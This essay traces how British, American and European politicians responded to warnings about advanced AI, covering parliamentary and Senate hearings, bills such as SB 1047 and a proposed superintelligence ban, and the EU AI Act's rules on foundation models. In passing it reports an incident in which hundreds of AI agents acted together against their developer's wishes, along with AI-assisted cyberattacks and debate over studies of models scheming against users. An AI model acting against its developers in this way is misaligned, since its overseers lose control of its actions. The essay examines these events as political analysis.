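On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Liam Byrne, whose business committee had published *Guardrails for Growth* two weeks earlier, asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI with no people involved. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI" and then read from the letter.

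He read out the uncertain parts along with the alarming ones, but his own language was stronger. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", a prospect the directors had called highly uncertain. He also told MPs that AI could be a major force for good.

Much of the session concerned a different danger, the use of AI in cyberattacks. An attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These cases of misuse make AI seem dangerous to voters waiting for a benefit payment, but they are little evidence of whether AI systems will escape control.

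Burnham proposed that the G20 adopt a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit in that city, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
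- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The institute was to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The compact goes further than the Bletchley Declaration because it includes incident reports and outside checks, which a company either provides or doesn't. But it doesn't include the limit Amodei had just proposed on how fast AI may improve itself, or anything like the ban in Sobel's bill. On the scale of uptake, it would be another political commitment.

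The compact also needs the agreement of governments that do not share Burnham's view. Associated Press (2026) contrasted his warning with the position of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump's government gives the institute's American counterpart about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. G20 leaders normally act by consensus, so one refusal could reduce the compact to non-binding wording.

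Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the summit. But two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated law at home, a sequence Byrne's committee had just advised against.

### Is the institute an independent witness?

Prominent people who feared advanced AI helped to create the institute, and a Prime Minister now cites it as his authority for that fear. A sceptic could call this circular. Many of the same people are still involved. De Zoete moved from Sunak's office to the institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI and was advising Starmer while holding that post, as The Star noted in May. The day before the institute's letter, Burnham phoned Amodei and Hassabis, two of the three executives who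 had met Sunak in 2023, and he planned to call Altman, the third.

Clifford's career strengthens the suspicion. He had helped connect Downing Street to the AI companies, and by September 2026 he had accepted a senior role at one of them, Anthropic, while remaining chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, described the new job as global lobbying and the arrangement as "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter that the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). However, Clifford no longer advised the Prime Minister and did not write the institute's warning.

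Connections like these can explain why the institute looks for dangerous abilities, but they don't explain what it finds. Its cyber results are the best evidence of independence, because its own staff run the tests and a model could fail them. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes a new test that the institute expected to use for months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, and Burnham received the result before he spoke. The tested version lacked the public version's protections, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could get the model to do the same.

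The longer trend points the same way. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) cites figures from the institute showing that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five months. Someone could check the method and accept these figures without ever having worried about superintelligence.

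Staff at the institute have also published work that was awkward for people who share its founding concern, which suggests that it does not exist only to amplify alarm. In 2025 a group of its researchers, led by Christopher Summerfield, criticised studies that claimed to show AI models scheming against their users. The group compared these studies to 1970s experiments in which researchers believed they had taught apes sign language. It said the studies relied on anecdotes, lacked controls and tended to attribute human motives to machines.

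The evidence for the November letter's central claim is weaker. Outsiders need a company's records to measure how much of its research AI performs, so the institute used what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to share. The companies may exaggerate the figures to impress investors or understate them to avoid regulation, and the institute has limited means of detecting either.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, provides a partial check. It examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, though with considerable uncertainty. But Anthropic removed commercially sensitive passages from the published report and refused to show them to Byrne's committee. White (2026), writing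 for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

No test can yet settle whether faster research would lead to losing control of it. De Zoete and Burnikell made an informed judgement on that question and labelled it as a judgement. Its official letterhead gives it more authority in Parliament than an open letter would have, though the argument is much the same as the one Amodei and the company employees had made in public that summer and autumn.

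Companies can also decide what the institute sees. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* repeats a *Financial Times* report from September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Parliament has also had difficulty questioning the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to de Zoete in September that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The institute gave evidence in October, on the same day as the companies whose models it tests.

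## The United States Congress

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so Congress could bind them more directly than any other legislature. Any member can introduce a bill, but to become law it must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, and avoid a presidential veto. Since 2023 members have heard Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Russell and Hinton in person. By early December 2026 members had proposed laws to audit, switch off or ban the most advanced AI systems, but Congress had passed none of them.

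### Two hearings in 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks after Hinton announced that he had left Google, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing an imitation of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT.

Altman asked for regulation and suggested that the government license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everybody. Altman answered that a new agency should grant licences, revoke them if necessary, and test whether a model could copy itself and escape.

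The danger of extinction otherwise got little attention, partly because of a misunderstanding. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 remark about the threat superhuman AI posed to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Altman went along with this and talked about employment. Marcus pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but didn't explain how.

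Marcus himself was more worried about machine-made lies, bad medical advice and manipulated elections, and thought that general AI might be 50 years away. He wanted a Cabinet-level agency and an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Montgomery called AI a tool and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of it rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not remember companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough.

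At the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July, by contrast, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all took loss of control seriously, although Amodei spent most of his opening statement on misuse. He said that AI could fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and that within two or three years it might fill in all of them. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, and the United States to secure its supply of advanced chips. He expected the danger from truly autonomous models to come later, though perhaps not much later.

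Bengio told the senators that he used to think human-level AI was centuries away, but now thought it could be years or decades away. He asked for licences, independent audits, and secure laboratories in several countries that would develop defences against rogue AI. By his own calculation, good regulation could make a rogue system perhaps a hundred times less likely. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, which collects the most alarming passages, does not show how he reached this figure.

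In *AI Regulation*, Russell (2023) asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He said humanity had responded to Turing's 1951 warning as if sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens. His proposals included a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and compulsory recall of systems that break the rules. He reasoned that a company facing a recall would have to learn how its own product worked.

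The senators still asked mostly about other things. Blumenthal first asked each witness about the 2024 election. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic and said his "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations control AI and behave like governments. He also asked what would happen to the chip supply if China invaded Taiwan.

Blumenthal's own language had changed a good deal, however. In May he had taken a sentence about human extinction to be about jobs. In July, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he spoke of an "existential threat" and of machines that resist being turned off, and he wanted an agency that would research countermeasures as well as enforce rules. He took up Russell's joke about the email, calling the message a siren. The next day his office's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* repeated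 his warning about what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it".

This is fairly good evidence that the experts influenced him, because he said their written testimony had reinforced the nightmares. But he also said people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was scary, and the extinction statement had come out between the two hearings. He had also met Altman and Montgomery privately before May, but those meetings had not prevented the misunderstanding.

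### Closed forums and a framework on extreme risks

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would license the most advanced general-purpose models through an independent body. Their proposal closely resembled what Altman had asked for in May. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, instead wanted all senators to learn about AI together before any committee wrote a bill, so with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues he organised nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums.

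The first forum, on 13 September, included Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Gates, Nadella, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. About half of the 22 guests were current or former heads of technology companies. More than 60 senators attended. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI and reported that all of them raised their hands, though this did not commit them to any specific policy. Musk told reporters afterwards that there was an above-zero chance that AI would kill everyone.

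Critics objected to the guest list and the private format. Hawley did not attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and could not see why Congress should ask monopolists for advice in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that senators had to sit and listen to billionaires without questioning them. Executives of Microsoft and Nvidia had testified at an ordinary public hearing the day before, as Miller (2023) notes in *Transcript*.

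Later guest lists were broader. The eighth forum, in December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado, who thought the danger exaggerated. People who had spent twenty years on the fringes of computer science could now explain superintelligence to the Senate leadership, though they shared the time with skeptics of equal standing who told the senators not to worry.

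Schumer's Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap in May 2024. The Association of American Universities summarises the roadmap's main request as $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. On extreme risks, the group mostly referred the matter back to the committees, asking them to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release. In December, a House task force published a 253-page report with 89 recommendations, described in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The task force advised Congress to proceed incrementally.

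In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, sent Schumer's group the most specific plan of that period. It covered the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were. Developers would have to notify the government before training such a model, protect it from theft, and obtain a licence before releasing it. The senators limited the plan to misuse and left out loss of control, which made it easier to defend to colleagues who thought superintelligence was science fiction.

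That December they turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The title suggests they thought an appeal to American dominance would win over their colleagues. The bill expired two weeks later with that Congress, and Romney retired. The closest thing to a binding federal rule on frontier AI had been President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

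### Scientists divide over SB 1047

California, where many of the companies are based, came closer than Congress to passing a law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and protect employees who reported dangers. The state could sue a developer that had not taken reasonable care if its model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

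Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that it required little more than the tests the companies had already promised to run. Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also supported it. Anthropic at first asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the power to sue before harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

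LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose image database helped start the deep-learning boom, opposed the bill. Li argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would deter companies from sharing models that universities depend on. Ng said the bill should regulate applications rather than the technology, and compared it to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible for a bomb that contained one. LeCun thought the bill's premise was an illusion promoted by a few think tanks. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Congress was not making rules for AI at the time, but OpenAI wanted the rules to come from Congress.

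Each side accused the other of having a financial interest in the bill. Li had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen's investment firm, which lobbied against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had helped draft the bill, had co-founded a company that sold safety testing. He gave up his stake after critics complained.

Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on where people used them. He argued that it might therefore miss a small, dangerous model and give the public false confidence. He then asked Li and others to advise him on a replacement. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a lighter law on safety plans and incident reports, and New York followed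 with its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

Newsom's objection is reasonable, but size was the only thing a regulator could measure before a model existed, and a size threshold can be combined with rules on use. The split among scientists probably mattered as much as the reasoning. In Haas's account, officials defer to experts who agree with one another. Here, a governor could choose between two groups of distinguished experts, one of which favored the same outcome as the state's largest industry.

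Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was among the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, but two years later he co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

### Altman's second testimony and the fight over state laws

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted less regulation. At the hearing, called "Winning the AI Race", Altman said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, although he had suggested almost exactly that requirement two years earlier.

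There are some innocent explanations for Altman's change of position on licences. In 2023 he had proposed them only for models above a threshold, and he still accepted what he called sensible regulation. He had also since seen the European Union write its own rules. But the 2023 proposal was aimed at highly capable models, and OpenAI's models were far more capable by 2025, so by his earlier reasoning he should have been keener on licences. His political audience had changed more than the case for licences had. Senators who had treated his request for regulation as historic had some reason to feel misled.

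Republican leaders then tried to stop the states from filling the gap by proposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, later cut to five years and tied to federal broadband money. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*, attributes much of the opposition to worries about child safety and copyright, so the vote is poor evidence that senators feared superintelligence. In December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered onerous. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report objections from governors and members of Congress in both parties.

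### Spring and autumn 2026

In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a round table on AI and American power. William Timmons asked about fake pornography, and Eric Burlison asked how districts could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The Associated Press article *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that many members were nervous about Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability. Concern about advanced AI had therefore reached ordinary members of both parties three months before the Hugging Face attack, though only as one worry among many.

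The attack, and then Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in September, led worried members of Congress to introduce bills. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, who thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Politicians had heard from Bengio and Russell three years earlier, but at that time had no incident to connect with the warning.

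Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, and Blumenthal sent Altman his own questions about the attack. In 2023 Hawley had listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. His new inquiry concerned hundreds of AI agents that had acted together against their developer's wishes, a case much closer to what Russell had described to him. Hawley did not have to change his mind about superintelligence to pursue it, because he could still treat it as a large company failing to control its product.

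Hinton briefed members privately in the week of 14 September, probably at the meeting to which Senator Bernie Sanders had invited his colleagues. When they asked how long they had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." Nobody can verify such a deadline. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and told journalists that AI was now designing better AI. House members left for the election campaign that week.

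They left behind a pile of bills, which differ a great deal in what they would require.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Oblige developers to keep a means of shutting systems down; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown |
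| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have the national standards institute write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently; pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules |

Obernolte and Lieu had led the House task force that recommended an incremental approach in 2024, so their bills show how far cautious members had moved. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to July, the month of the attack, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June. If the June date is right, the attack cannot have prompted the act. Lieu and Moran introduced their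 bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and had very likely drafted most of it beforehand. ControlAI's bill in Britain was also ready when people began to pay attention.

Sanders and Casar went furthest, with a bill that would ban AI systems that exceed human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people or modifying themselves. Sobel's bill, introduced in the House of Commons two weeks earlier, takes the same approach, although Sanders and Casar had announced theirs first.

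*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. That threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's, and outside researchers think GPT-4 exceeded it in 2022. The ban on deception is also awkward, because existing chatbots can deceive people. The bill would stop a great deal of current work, though Casar insisted that it would not stop all AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which itself worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban.

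Trump dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Huang. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. The accord has no legal force but leaves room for later regulation, and Trump described the approach as self-policing. On the scale of uptake, it is a political commitment by the president and the companies, not by Congress. It may also have made legislation harder to pass, since members who did not want a law could cite the accord.

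### Since the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that they hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll doesn't show that they were voting about extinction, and Landes points out that the local ballot measures against data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on services.

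The new Congress does not meet until January, and the outgoing one has mostly argued about who should work on AI. Three Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego, Ben Ray Luján and John Hickenlooper, have each asked for a special committee on AI. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He cited the July attacks and the British AI Security Institute's tests, and added that Congress should not assume every prediction about AI will come true.

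In November the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic leadership, proposed that the House and Senate form a joint select committee on AI. Its paper, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, gives automated AI research as the reason.

The leaders of existing committees are less keen. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details, and Sanders did not commit himself either, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cruz said that taking AI away from committees such as his "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee and challenged Schumer for the leadership. Schumer won on 1 December without saying what he thought of the idea. Hickenlooper complained that there had been too little progress in the three years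 since Schumer's working group and its forums, and a new committee could easily achieve just as little.

House members have also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and is led by two Democrats and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus cannot pass legislation, but it plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the most developed bill on frontier AI, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the central concern. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. If he doesn't, the bill will lose its Republican author.

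Khanna plans another bill, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. Sanders told the Senate in the first week of December that AI should be considered a national emergency. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

### Why so much attention produced so little law

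Doubts about the evidence were a good reason for caution in 2023. The witnesses were making forecasts, they disagreed about dates by decades, and no AI system had yet done anything like what they feared. Congress can act on AI when the harm is already visible. In 2025 it passed by huge majorities the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI.

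In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) argues that companies learn how to make AI safe by releasing and experimenting with it, and that laws based on existential risk prevent this learning. He wants society to tolerate small, varied errors. This is sensible for most software, but people who fear loss of control are worried about one large error, which his argument does not address. Since July 2026, sceptics have also had to explain an actual incident. Some have questioned the motives of the people giving warnings. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks, for example, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with campaign groups. Coxon said that leaving was his own decision.

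Lobbying explains some of the rest. OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed oversight while privately warning against rules they found too heavy. They also disagree with one another, as Altman and Montgomery did in 2023, so a member looking for a proposal that the industry accepts will not find one. The industry's influence has limits, however. Many companies wanted the moratorium on state laws, but 99 senators voted it down. Lobbyists in Washington have been much better at stopping bills than at passing them, and they can usually stop a bill because the system offers so many ways to do so.

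Competition with China has probably shaped the debate more. In November 2024, a commission that Congress had created recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build general AI before China did, according to The Washington Times (2024). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026 because "we will lose our edge to China", as quoted in WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He told the companies to slow themselves down if they wanted to, although they had just said that none of them could do this alone.

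The same rivalry has increased support for the experts' advice on chips, since members could support limits on chip sales to China without believing anything about superintelligence. Amodei's first recommendation to the Senate in 2023 was to secure the supply of chips, and Hawley took it up immediately. In late 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill.

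Party control matters less than it seems to. Democrats held the Senate and the White House in 2023 and 2024, when Schumer ran his forums, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI. It has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, although supporting one doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. Hawley said in July 2023 that he had seen a lot of talk about big technology companies but "absolutely zero movement" on the Senate floor. Much of the apparent resistance to concern about advanced AI is therefore Congress's usual inaction on technology.

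The president's position is a firmer obstacle for the next two years. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for laws on children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not on loss of control. If Trump vetoes a stronger bill, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans would have to join them.

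## The European Union, where the concern reached binding law

The European Union had been negotiating an AI law for two years when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in 2023, while Congress had no AI bill close to a vote. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each amend the proposal and then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. This process produced the AI Act in 2024. The act applies to any company that sells in the EU, including American ones, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks such as loss of control.

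### A sentence about survival

The Parliament had considered the idea long before ChatGPT. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, later wrote the group's draft report. In *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, Delvaux (2016) warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that if people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its capacity "to ensure the survival of the species". Most of the draft covered other issues, such as who pays when a robot injures somebody.

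Several members tried to change that sentence, and the European Parliament published their amendments. The liberals Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the prediction about intelligence but cut everything about control and survival. Delvaux herself proposed replacing "a few decades" with a long-term perspective. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), combines her change with Voss's, leaving only a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Members also dropped an aside about robots becoming self-aware but kept an opening reference to Frankenstein's monster.

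The adopted resolution still addresses the subject in two passages. It calls it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times, and it asks for research into possible long-term risks. Neither passage is in the corresponding part of Delvaux's draft. But the demand for control comes in a paragraph that also raises concerns about children and elderly people growing attached to robots, so a member could support it without having thought about superintelligence.

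Famous scientists had little visible effect on the wording. The Greek member Notis Marias proposed a sentence that cited "Steven Hawking" among scholars with objections to AI, but it did not reach the final text. The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose a law on robots and liability.

### How a law about uses came to cover models

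The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as social scoring, and setting strict requirements for others, such as software that helps decide who gets a job. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that a model that can do almost anything is hard to place in such a scheme because it has no particular purpose. Later in 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI. Its main effect would have been to exempt the makers of these systems unless they sold them for a regulated use.

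The Future of Life Institute opposed exempting general-purpose AI from the Act. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, warns that an exemption would leave small European firms responsible for American or Chinese models they could not inspect. It also warns that flaws in one model, such as anti-Muslim bias, extremist content or leaks of personal data, could spread to hundreds of products. The institute asked that developers look for foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and pass an outside assessment before selling a system.

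The paper mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, although the institute had organised the best-known letters on the subject. Much of its case came from ALLAI, a group concerned with responsible AI. The arguments were sound in their own right, and Voss had already suggested a similar definition of general-purpose AI. They also show that people who fear superintelligence can help shape a law without persuading any legislator to share that fear, which makes their influence hard to trace in speeches and recitals.

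The member states settled their position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. They agreed that some requirements for high-risk AI should apply to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the Commission, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. General-purpose AI was in the bill before the public had heard of ChatGPT, but nobody had decided what its makers would have to do.

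ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Twelve members of the Parliament answered the pause letter on 17 April, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023). The twelve included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two rapporteurs steering the bill through the Parliament, and Voss, who had cut the words about control from Delvaux's draft.

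In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), members of the Parliament promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", meaning large models that other products build on. They asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a world summit, and told companies to keep control of the AI they were building. They shared some of the pause letter's concerns and agreed with what they took to be its core message, that the subject needed political attention, but rejected its "more alarmist statements". Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* quotes Tudorache calling the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" and also "another signal".

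This letter is unusually good evidence because the members described what had influenced them. They wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, the public's wide access to it and its rapid improvement had prompted them "to pause and reflect on our work". They only "took note" of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Politicians may prefer to credit events rather than campaigners, but these members did not have to mention the pause letter at all.

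Critics of the existential-risk concern wanted broad coverage too. In the same month, Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and others, with more than 50 further signatories, argued in a policy brief that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and must not be exempt (AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*). Researchers who disagreed about extinction thus all advised legislators in Brussels to cover these models, whereas scientists later split over California's SB 1047.

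The Parliament adopted its position in June, which included duties covering every foundation model. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) now opened with the warnings of "eminent pioneers" about the safety of advanced AI. The institute's paper from the year before had not used such warnings. In the meantime, Hinton had left Google, and appealing to famous scientists had become a more respectable way to address legislators.

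### The dispute of November 2023

Opposition came first from companies. The Lincoln Daily News reported that executives from firms across Europe published a letter against the Parliament's draft on 30 June, and that LeCun also signed it. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* counts 150 companies behind the letter and names Cédric O among its initiators. O, a former French digital minister, was by then advising Mistral, a young Paris company that builds language models. The signatories argued that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

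By mid-November Spain, which chaired the Council, had proposed a compromise with basic transparency duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for very widely used ones (Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*). But France, Germany and Italy had turned against any binding rules for the models themselves. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that the Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting on 9 November two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm attributes the three countries' reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

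In a joint paper, the three governments proposed instead that the law regulate AI systems and their uses, while developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets about each model. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that they called this "mandatory self-regulation" and wanted leeway on sanctions. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed out that these were the EU's three biggest economies, and that the negotiators had hoped to finish within two weeks.

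The argument had some merit. Europe had few companies that could compete with OpenAI, and heavy paperwork would cost a start-up proportionally more than a large one. The Act had also regulated uses of AI from the start. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies such as OpenAI already sold access to their models as products. It also cited what Washington and London were doing about powerful models as a reason for the EU to act.

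Within days, the scientists Hinton, Bengio and Marcus signed a letter warning that self-regulation would probably fall dramatically short of what safety required. According to The Innovator's *News In Context*, they reasoned that a foundation model is a single point of failure for thousands of products, and that one unsafe model could endanger the public even if every other company behaved well. Separate letters went to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz on 26 November (Euronews (2023)) and to the German government two days later (Verfassungsblog (2023)).

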